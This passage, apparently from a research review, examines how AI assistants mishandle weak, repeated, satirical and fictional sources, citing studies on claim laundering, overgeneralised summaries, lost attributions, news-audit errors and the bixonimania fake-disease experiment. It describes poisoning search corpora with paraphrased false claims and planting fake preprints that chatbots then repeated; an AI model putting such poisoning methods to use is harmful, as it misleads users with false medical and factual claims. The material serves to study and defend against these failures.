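The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government and social media. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 to 9.55 points (79.2%). Without repetition, the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. When the repeated claim came from social media instead, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The method preserves the original model's ranking of sources, including any preference for popular ones. Schuster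 and colleagues tested it on one small model and simple tables, and say they do not know whether it works in more realistic settings.

Repetition affects models differently. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models a simulated social media feed that repeated one statement. Gemma-3-4B rated that statement as more true than new ones. Qwen2.5-7B rated it as more true, but also more interesting and important, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change.

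*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, November 2026) found a wide gap between older and newer models. It shows a model five pages that repeat a claim in different words but all derive from one weak source. In the main example, every page says that the fictional Veramoor was founded in 1204, and the original source is an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Over 100 such sets, GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established 96% of the time, GPT-4o 72% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. The figure was 5% for o3 and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. These four models still accepted 79–100% of similar claims that had independent records behind them, so they were not rejecting everything. Unlike the SMeL Test, *LaunderBench* lets a model pass by reporting the claim and saying where it came from.

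In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared an origin, and in 93 when there were two independent origins. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 53 and 62 cases, respectively. Sonnet had done well earlier because the original page admitted its weakness, and without that admission it made little use of the citations. This matters for cases like the Cwmbran roundabouts, where a search may return only copies that lack the original's correction.

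Copies can also keep models from finding better evidence. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. This overturned 58–73% of the previously correct answers from search agents, all built on fairly small open models. In a closer analysis of three agents, when they still found the original evidence, they followed the false claim 25–34% of the time, about as often as with a single copy. When they missed that evidence, they followed the claim 70–85% of the time. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. Training agents to search past the copies reduced the overall rate to 29–31%.

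A single page can mislead a model if it states a wrong answer directly. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents on questions whose answers must be worked out from records. Adding one plausible document with a wrong answer cut the accuracy of four otherwise strong models by 66–88 percentage points.

### From judgement to answer

Models often describe a source correctly but then ignore that description when they use it. All the models in the SMeL Test could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately. In one summary task, Gemini noted in its reasoning that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source" and should be used only if another document supported it. No other document did, but Gemini's draft still said that the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants", and the final summary named a Climate Resilience Grant Program that existed only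 in the story. The word "may" suggests some doubt but doesn't tell the reader that the program came from fiction.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number. In one, an analyst puts customer retention at 49%, while the others put it at about 82%, and supports this with a confidence interval (a statistical margin of error) far too narrow for the sample. When shown such a claim by itself, each model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When the claim appeared in a chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistics most often, in 29% of its reasoning traces, and in about half of those it endorsed the analyst anyway. In one trace, a model notes that "Something seems off" and then gives the analysis significant weight.

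Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt with a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They measured the analyst's pull on the estimate on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the analyst. They conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4. With the checklist, the pull of impossible statistics on its estimates fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But the checklist is unrealistic, since nobody running a search engine knows in advance which error a page contains.

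A model's stated view of a source therefore does not reliably predict its answers. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the replies usually matched the models' behaviour but significantly contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before reconsidering their answers. These ratings correlated moderately with the published ratings (0.41) and with the changes in the models' answers (0.46), so information about reliability was lost both when the models rated the sites and when they revised their answers. A label can also affect a model's rating without affecting what it does. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it. In the matched cases where that answer was wrong, they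 corrected it every time, whoever the supposed author was.

Telling a model explicitly how well supported a claim is helps much more than leaving the model to infer it. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly labelled 97 of the 100 LaunderBench cases in which the claim had a weak origin. Jiao and colleagues then had it summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When they attached GPT-4o's own label to the summary, only 3 answers did. With correct labels from Opus 4.8, four older OpenAI models presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all the well-supported ones.

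This makes the answer depend heavily on the label. When Jiao and colleagues used a deliberately poor labeller, the answering models accepted 159 of the 164 weak claims that the labeller had wrongly marked as independent. The labels in their study also cover only a claim's origin, not conditions such as the unchlorinated water in the aquarium tip.

As *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a label inside the retrieved text is also only a claim about origin. Whoever writes the text can fake it. A web address from the system's own crawl record is harder to forge than a name on the page, though the rocks answer showed that even a genuine address can mislead.

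## How hedges and attributions change when the answer is written

Once a model has read its sources, it still has to put them into its own words. Small edits at this stage can make an answer endorse advice much more strongly than its source did. Suppose that owners of one type of coffee machine are discussing limescale on a forum, and a search finds the sentence "A few users in this thread say vinegar seemed to work for them." Four edits turn this into an instruction:

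| Edit | Sentence after the edit |
|---|---|
| Drop the speaker | "Vinegar seemed to work for a few people." |
| Widen the scope | "Vinegar seemed to work." |
| Remove the hedge | "Vinegar worked." |
| Turn past experience into instruction | "Vinegar works, so use it." |

Each edit makes the sentence shorter or more direct, and none of them is always wrong. Vinegar dissolves limescale no matter who recommends it, so an answer can state that firmly. Its effect on a particular machine's seals is less certain, and the last sentence does not mention that the users all owned the same type. A better answer would be "Vinegar removes limescale, but check that your machine's manual allows it."

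### Wider claims

Scientific papers are a good place to look for these edits, because their authors usually word conclusions carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders then classed each original and each summary as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features:

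- a generic claim, which covers a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, since the past tense ties a result to the people in the study
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients", where a description would only report that patients benefited

A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it was generalised and the original was not. One original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

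The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts the newer models overgeneralised with three prompts. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalised, so the highest possible score was 80%.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
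| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised summary, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. The prompt may also have led to longer summaries, which would fail more often because a single generalised conclusion is enough to fail a summary. The analysis did not control for length.

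Temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, had a clearer effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use ordinary chat apps usually can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which specialists write for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The three AI tools in this comparison had almost five times the specialists' odds of producing a generalised summary. Odds ratios can make a difference seem larger than the percentages do. For example, Peters and Chin-Yee put Llama 3.3's tendency to generalise at 39 times that of the original abstracts, while the share of generalised texts rose from 20% to 89% with the plain request. They also point out that press officers, who have more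 reason to exaggerate, might do worse than the specialists.

They conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more, but the trend is uneven. With the plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 14 more generalised texts than there were among the 100 medical abstracts. The increase was 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, but only 21 for the later ChatGPT-4.5. The tests ended in March 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models behave.

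The scoring also treats every wider claim as an error, whether or not the evidence supports it. This is reasonable when someone asked for a summary, but it can penalise good advice, because the present tense is the right way to tell a reader about a well-established result.

The four older models rarely turned a description into a recommendation, doing so in no more than 5% of summaries. However, these models had been asked to summarise. Someone who asks how to descale a coffee machine wants an instruction, so models probably make this change more often when they answer practical questions.

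### Missing hedges

A claim can become broader and still keep a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the broader claims contained words such as "suggests" or "may". Hedges like these are typical of formal writing, and there is some evidence that they survive rewriting better than conversational hedges.

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection in Japanese YouTube Videos*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied 74 long videos. They counted formal hedges, such as the Japanese for "it is considered that" and "in some cases", and conversational ones, such as "I wonder" and "kind of". When a small model summarised the transcripts, conversational hedges fell more than formal ones. A retrieval system that selected relevant parts of each transcript significantly reduced only the conversational hedges. A third method, which copied out the medical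 sentences word for word, changed the rate of either kind by at most about one hedge per thousand words.

If the same happens with written advice in other languages, forum posts will lose more of their caution than guidance from professional bodies. A model that drops a hobbyist's "might just be my machine, I dunno" but keeps a guideline's "in some cases" makes the hobbyist sound more certain than the guideline.

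The summaries also contained fewer words that express certainty, so they did not simply become more assertive. They lost emotional and social language, while institutional and technical terms became more prominent. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes made poor videos look more coherent and authoritative.

They tested the effect by asking another model to judge whether each video was real or fake, where "fake" meant false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers' health. With full transcripts, the model mistook one of the 64 fake videos for a real one. With summaries it mistook 32, with retrieved passages 14 and with copied sentences nine. But it also wrongly rejected six of the ten real videos with full transcripts, compared with two with summaries, so part of the difference may be a general shift towards answering "real". The experiment also can't show how much the missing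 hedges contributed, because the summaries differed from the transcripts in many other ways.

### Lost and invented speakers

Journalists need to know who made each claim, so they are likely to notice when a model leaves that out. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They gave the tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok, then asked questions a reporter might ask.

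Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. These rates are rough because there were so few answers and only one person checked them. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they turned someone's opinion into a general statement, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. In one case, a tool presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as undisputed. Sometimes the tools kept a hedge, such as "is seen as", without saying who saw it that way.

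The tools also made up parts of the setting, describing an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the documents supported this. An assistant that tells readers about the setting is making another claim, which can be wrong, so a phrase like "according to a hobby forum" helps only if the advice came from one.

A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found similar problems in answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025 to 30 questions based on what people search for.

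The journalists found a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants combined.

The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU thinks this may be why Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. Still, about a third of the answers from each of the other assistants had a significant problem of some kind.

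The journalists also rated whether each answer made clear what was opinion and what was fact. They found significant problems in 6% of answers, with little difference between the assistants, and at least minor problems in 24%. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. In another answer, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it.

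Some answers attributed opinions to the wrong source. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. A reader who sees a named source has no reason to suspect that the opinion belongs to someone else.

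Assistants can also choose the wrong hedge. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecast model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity gave the range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". This wording makes a forecast look like a count that officials had yet to check.

Assistants may be getting better at separating opinion from fact. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems of this kind fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the BBC checked only a few hundred answers each time and used different versions of some assistants.

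No second international round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still used the 2025 figures when covering an EBU event. Other groups have published newer audits. Jordaan (2026) writes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can now get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

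### Four ways a citation can fail

The EBU published its examples separately in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts them into more than 30 types of error. For a reader who wants to check an answer against its source, four failures matter most:

| Failure | Example from the EBU | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Gemini said encounters with wild boars are "very rare" and gave no link. | Look for a link. |
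| Wrong citation | ChatGPT gave figures for China's exports that were in neither of its sources. | Open the link and look for the claim. |
| Right citation, changed claim | ChatGPT said climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analysed" weather events, but researchers had analysed only 29. | Compare the claim with the source's wording. |
| Right citation, setting left out | Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people hate Tesla, without saying it was satire. | Find out what kind of page it is. |

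Software can easily find answers without links. The EBU searched for "http" and found that 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Wrong citations are harder to find because someone has to read the cited page. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Journalists in the study said checking one answer could take hours, and few ordinary readers will spend that long.

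A changed claim is harder to notice because the source discusses the subject and may contain the same numbers. In the weather example, both 25 and 219 appear in the source. But 25 out of 219 is 11%, while 25 out of the 29 events that researchers could analyse is 86%. A reader who searched the page for "219" would find it and might conclude that the answer was correct.

Even a careful comparison of an answer's wording with its source may not reveal that the answer left out the setting. Perplexity's answer warned that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostile reactions. That claim came from the column, so the answer could pass a check of whether its source supports it. The EBU also assessed sourcing mainly by whether the cited sources supported the claims. Its toolkit counts satire as an inappropriate source for a factual answer, but the published results don't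 report such cases separately. The 31% figure therefore doesn't measure how often assistants leave out the setting.

One answer can combine several of these failures. On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that he "allegedly" had, according to a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", and repeated a lewd joke about his right arm. Gemini didn't mention that the segment was satire. It also added words to a quotation from the segment, and its link led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

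This answer named the broadcaster and the segment, and it hedged with "allegedly". But news reports use "allegedly" for serious accusations, so the word made the joke look more like journalism. A correct link might have helped readers recognise the humour in the segment, but the answer would still have presented comedy as evidence.

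## Advice from satire, jokes and fiction

Gemini treated a joke as a factual claim when it used Radio France's comedy segment as evidence about Elon Musk. A fact-checker who marked the comedian's line "false" would make a similar mistake, because the comedian never claimed it was true. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the philosopher John Searle explains that anyone who asserts something takes on obligations, such as believing it and having evidence for it. A journalist who guesses that a minister has resigned and reports it breaks these rules, but a novelist can write the same sentence without breaking them, because the novelist is only pretending to assert it and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

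Searle also argued that nothing in a text's wording makes it fiction. The same paragraph could open a novel or a memoir, and only the author's intention decides which. Readers usually learn that intention from outside the paragraph, for example from a book's cover or a newspaper's name. Cleaning and chunking often remove this information.

The pretence need not cover a whole work. Searle took the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a real assertion by Tolstoy. In satire, sincere and pretended statements can be harder to tell apart. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. Near the end he dismisses "other expedients" that Swift supported, such as taxing absentee landlords and buying Irish goods. A model would therefore go wrong if it believed the pamphlet and recommended cannibalism,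 or if it rejected every proposal the pamphlet mentions, including the ones Swift supported.

In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), David Lewis considered why it seems true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, although Holmes never existed. He treated the claim as short for "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". Speakers drop the opening phrase when everyone knows they mean the stories, but this becomes risky once they mix in outside facts. According to Lewis, the building at Holmes's address was really a bank, but it does not follow that Holmes lived in a bank. Readers make a similar mistake when they come away from novels believing false claims.

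Stories leave most things unsaid, so Lewis needed a rule for filling the gaps. His first analysis considers worlds where story f is told as known fact. "In story f, P" is true if some such world where P is true differs less from the real world than any such world where P is false. "The Speckled Band" is a problem for this analysis. Holmes works out that a deadly snake climbed a bell rope, but the zoologist Carl Gans identified the snake as a Russell's viper, which cannot climb ropes, so on the first analysis Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis's second analysis replaces the real world with the world as the author's community believed it to be. On that analysis the snake can climb the rope, because Conan Doyle's readers knew of no reason it couldn't.

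A remedy in an old novel may work because the novelist's first readers believed in it. If a character recovers from a fever after a doctor bleeds him, the recovery is at best evidence of what people believed at the time.

### What the author expects readers to notice

A satirist expects readers to notice that a story is untrue and to see who or what it mocks, while a hoaxer expects them to believe it, at least for a while. A parodist expects readers to recognise the original, so a parody of a diet book works only for people who know what diet books are like. A novelist expects readers to know before they start reading that the events are invented, and to go along with them.

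These expectations affect where the clues are. Satirists usually put some in the text, like the boulders in The Onion's article about eating rocks. Novelists don't need to, because readers know from the cover that the book is fiction. A passage from a realistic novel, read without the cover, can therefore be harder to recognise than a passage of satire. An April Fools' story, such as the one about Cwmbran's roundabouts, is a hoax that its author plans to reveal within hours.

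People sometimes remove satirical context deliberately. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man with no symptoms whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. According to Retraction Watch (2025), sleuths believed that its images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name. If they were right, someone knowingly took images from a satire and presented them as a real case.

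### Do models recognise satire?

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested whether models repeat satire as fact. They collected stories from The Onion, Le Gorafi in France and El Mundo Today in Spain, along with ironic forum posts, and turned them into serious questions. They gave the 17 models only the questions, so the test covers jokes that a model may have absorbed in training, not jokes retrieved by a search. The public version has 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish.

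The scoring depends on whether the question has a false premise. When it does, as in "What was the name of the first canine president of the US?", a model passes if it rejects the premise, says it knows of no such event, or plays along while making clear that the question is a joke. It fails if it gives any dog's name as fact, even one the satirist never used. When the question is reasonable and only the satirical answer is absurd, a model fails if it gives that answer, such as yoga for the second most common cause of death in the US. Any other answer passes, even a wrong one, so a high score shows that a model avoids repeating jokes but not that its answers are correct.

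Instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the satire, by up to 20%, including all three Claude models tested. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave no room for the explanation a correction needs. For example, when a question about a dog's name rests on a false premise, a model can give a name in a word or two but needs a sentence to correct the premise. The same problem may affect the answers shown above search results, which are short by design.

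One sample question is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. The story is a joke, but the sample wrong answer names Italy and credits the story to "reports from Le Monde and other news outlets".

Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and they agreed with human reviewers on about 95% of a sample of 99. The test left out reasoning models, and all 17 models tested date from 2025 or earlier. In December 2025, the company behind the test reported that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than those from 18 months before (Giskard, 2025). That finding is about factual accuracy in general and is now a year old.

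*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested models on 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, its Australian counterpart. Models had to name the real event, person or phenomenon that each article mocks and explain how the satire works. Gemini 3 Flash scored each part of the answer from 1 to 5.

The four small open models were better at explaining a joke than at identifying its target. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the four at explaining, averaged 3.80 for explanation on Onion articles but only 2.33 for the target. On Betoota articles it scored 3.57 and 1.97. Roughly half of the small models' outputs received the lowest score for the target, often because they described the article's invented characters and events as real. Two much stronger models did well on both. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6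 Sol scored 5.00 for explanation and 4.54 for the target, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.00 and 4.14.

These scores come from a prompt based on the critic Wayne Booth's idea of the unreliable narrator, whose account differs from what the author wants readers to think. The model is prompted to identify what kind of narrator is speaking, what the narrator presents, what the author means, and how the difference between the two creates the satire. This prompt improved explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons with a plain prompt. A version with the same four steps but no literary terms did even better in seven of eight comparisons, so most of the benefit probably came from dividing the task into steps.

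Both prompts assumed that the article was satire, so the study doesn't show whether a model would recognize the satire by itself. The target scores are also more reliable than the explanation scores, because the three human annotators agreed well about targets but poorly about the quality of explanations.

### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how web text ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light. They mentioned it in two blog posts and then put two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts studies before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April. *Bixonimania* (2024), which describes a randomised trial, followed on 6 May.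 She expected some kind of filter to keep the papers out of chatbots, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

The team planted many clues. The first paper's results section calls the 92% accuracy of its detection software an impressive feat, since "this entire paper is made up". The listed funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The second paper reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and finding the strongest effect in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser".

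Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024 of chatbots presenting the invented disease as real anyway. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini listed excessive blue light as the cause, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. The article doesn't report how often each chatbot made the mistake.

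Some of these answers came from questions that named the condition. The name was an almost perfect data void, because the team had invented it and written nearly everything that contained it. Other answers came from descriptions of symptoms, for which plenty of serious material exists. Osmanovic Thunström says that in those conversations the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

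A worried patient might steer a conversation in the same way. *Phare* tests whether models reject false claims, and 70 of the prompts in that test are about fictional diseases. Across the whole test, 10 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But these answers appeared within weeks, and new pages usually take months to reach users through training, which suggests that live search was at least as important. The first paper went online only on 26 April, so some of the April answers may have relied on the blog posts alone.

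Smithsonian magazine reports that some scientists cited the papers too. One example is *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* that November. Patients with more severe darkening had spent more time in front of screens, and the discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and links it to blue light. Most of these patients had brown discolouration, although the fake papers describe pink eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the peer-reviewed mention made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

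She also suspects that researchers increasingly take references from AI tools without reading them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. It also describes a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. But researchers were copying unread references long before chatbots existed, and it is unclear how bixonimania got into the *Cureus* study. A check for fabricated references would not have caught the bixonimania citation, because the preprint existed.

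*Cureus* retracted the study in March 2026, and *Nature* published an account of the experiment on 7 April. Three days later the server withdrew the second paper, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, three of the invented authors. The reason listed on its page is "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the first paper.

### Were the clues fair?

Osmanovic Thunström remembers the clues as very hard to miss, but her description in the interview combines two papers. She describes a methods section saying that both the entire paper and its 50 participants are made up. Those two statements come from different papers, and the one about the entire paper is in the middle of the results. Still, anyone who reads either paper in full will find plain statements that its patients are invented, and doesn't have to recognise a joke to understand them.

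A system that reads fragments could easily miss these statements. The first paper's abstract closely matches a question about the disease, but it reads like any other abstract, with no plain clue and a prevalence of about one person in 90,000. An expert might notice that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The only clue in the second abstract is the odd skin types. Most of the jokes are in the funding and acknowledgements sections at the end, which text-cleaning software might delete and few medical questions would match.

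The first paper even includes advice, because its discussion claims that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. The nearest admission that the disease is "made up" comes about 170 words earlier. A chunk of a few hundred tokens could include both sentences or only the advice, depending on where the software splits the text.

The clues were therefore fair to the researchers who cited the work in *Cureus*, since they should have read it, but not to a chatbot that received only an abstract. The chatbot could still have answered well without recognizing the joke. The server labels both papers as not peer-reviewed, and a search for the condition's name would have found hardly anything else. The chatbot could have said, "I found only an unreviewed preprint about this condition, and no medical reference work lists it." That would have been a good answer even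 if the paper had been serious. Developers also choose how much of a page their systems read, and a company that gives a medical chatbot only abstracts accepts that it will miss clues in the rest of the paper.

### Was the experiment ethical?

Osmanovic Thunström says that the team consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible, and that she made little effort to spread the name. Some risk remained because the first paper claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis. Someone with an eye infection might have tried the glasses for two weeks before getting treatment. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports that this happened.

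People who asked a chatbot about their sore eyes had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Critics made the same objection to a study that posted AI-written messages on a Reddit debating forum. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of that study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The Reddit researchers addressed forum members directly, while the bixonimania papers reached patients only through companies whose chatbots repeated them. Those companies share responsibility, but the bixonimania experiment could succeed only if products used by real patients gave them false information.

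Ahdritz and Kleiman avoided this problem by giving models planted documents in a closed test. This puts no patient at risk, but it cannot show that a commercial chatbot will pick up a fake paper from the open web. The bixonimania team showed that this can happen with two papers and a few blog posts. Their result is useful because someone selling a fake cure could do the same. It is harder to justify leaving the papers online uncorrected for about two years, long after chatbots first repeated their claims.

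In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asks whether the papers should stay online. If the server had deleted them, people who came across the name in an old citation or chatbot answer might have found no explanation. The server kept a page for the second paper and put "Withdrawn" at the start of the title. Search systems often keep a page's title, so this warning has a better chance of reaching a model than a note at the bottom would, although archived copies of the full text still lack it.

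### Four questions and how to answer them

An assistant that recognises a joke or a story still has to decide what to do with it. The sources in these examples are invented, except for the Sherlock Holmes story.

Suppose a user asks, "What setting should I use to iron my cat?" and the only matching page is a satirical column in which vets recommend the wool setting. A good answer would be, "No setting is safe, because an iron can burn a cat's skin. Brushing will smooth the coat, and a groomer or vet can remove any mats."

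This answer leaves the source out because the user hasn't mentioned the column and the model can already warn that irons burn without it. Describing the joke would only introduce a bad idea. If the user had written "I read that vets recommend the wool setting", the model should have added that the advice came from a satirical column. Otherwise the user would have two conflicting claims about what vets think and no explanation for the first. If the only source is satire and the model has no other information about the subject, it should say that instead of guessing.

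A user writes, "I've just spilled boiling water on my hand. What should I do?" The search returns a scene from a novel in which a ship's cook holds a boy's scalded arm under a pump for twenty minutes, then rubs it with goose fat. The cook is wrong about the fat but right about the water, since Britain's National Health Service also recommends twenty minutes under cool or lukewarm running water.

When the best search result for treating a burn is a scene from a novel, the assistant should check the scene against first-aid guidance and answer from the guidance. It has to check each step separately, because the scene may get one step right and the next wrong. It can then answer: "Hold your hand under cool running water for 20 minutes and take off any rings. Don't use ice, butter or cream. Then cover the burn loosely with cling film, and get medical help if it blisters." The assistant should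 say this firmly because the guidance supports it. Mentioning the cook in the novel would only slow down someone in pain.

If the user instead asks whether the cook's treatment would work, the answer should refer to the treatment in the novel: "The water would help, but the goose fat would not."

If a user asks what Watson gives the injured man in Conan Doyle's "The Engineer's Thumb", the right answer is "Water with a dash of brandy. He then cleans and bandages the wound." The story is the best authority on what its characters do. In Lewis's terms, the question already implies "in the story", so the answer doesn't need to add it.

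The user asked about the story, so checking the treatment elsewhere would make this answer worse. First-aiders now advise against giving a badly injured person anything to drink, in case the person needs surgery, but that doesn't change what happens in the story. A filter that removed all fiction would also remove the only source that can answer the question. The fan fiction that misled models about an agency's budget would likewise be an excellent source for a question about its own plot. But if the user then asks whether to give brandy to a brother who has just cut off a finger, the assistant has to stop relying on the story and give current medical advice.

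Satire can contain a true warning. Suppose a satirical article describes a man who mixed bleach with vinegar and made his bathroom "too fresh to breathe in", and a user who has seen it asks, "Is this true?" The assistant should check the danger in another source and tell the user that the article is satire. It could say, "The article is satire and the man is invented, but the danger is real. Bleach and vinegar together release chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. If you have mixed them, you should leave the room and get fresh air."

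The answer needs both parts, because a reader who learns only that the article is satire may conclude that the mixture is safe, and one who gets only the warning may think the man in the article exists. The small models in the study by Gupta and colleagues would probably do badly here, because they often treated invented characters as real and missed what the article was about. If a user asks only whether bleach and vinegar can be mixed, the assistant should give the same warning without mentioning the article, since "according to a satirical article" could make a real danger sound like part of the joke.

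## Advice from niche forums and from professional settings

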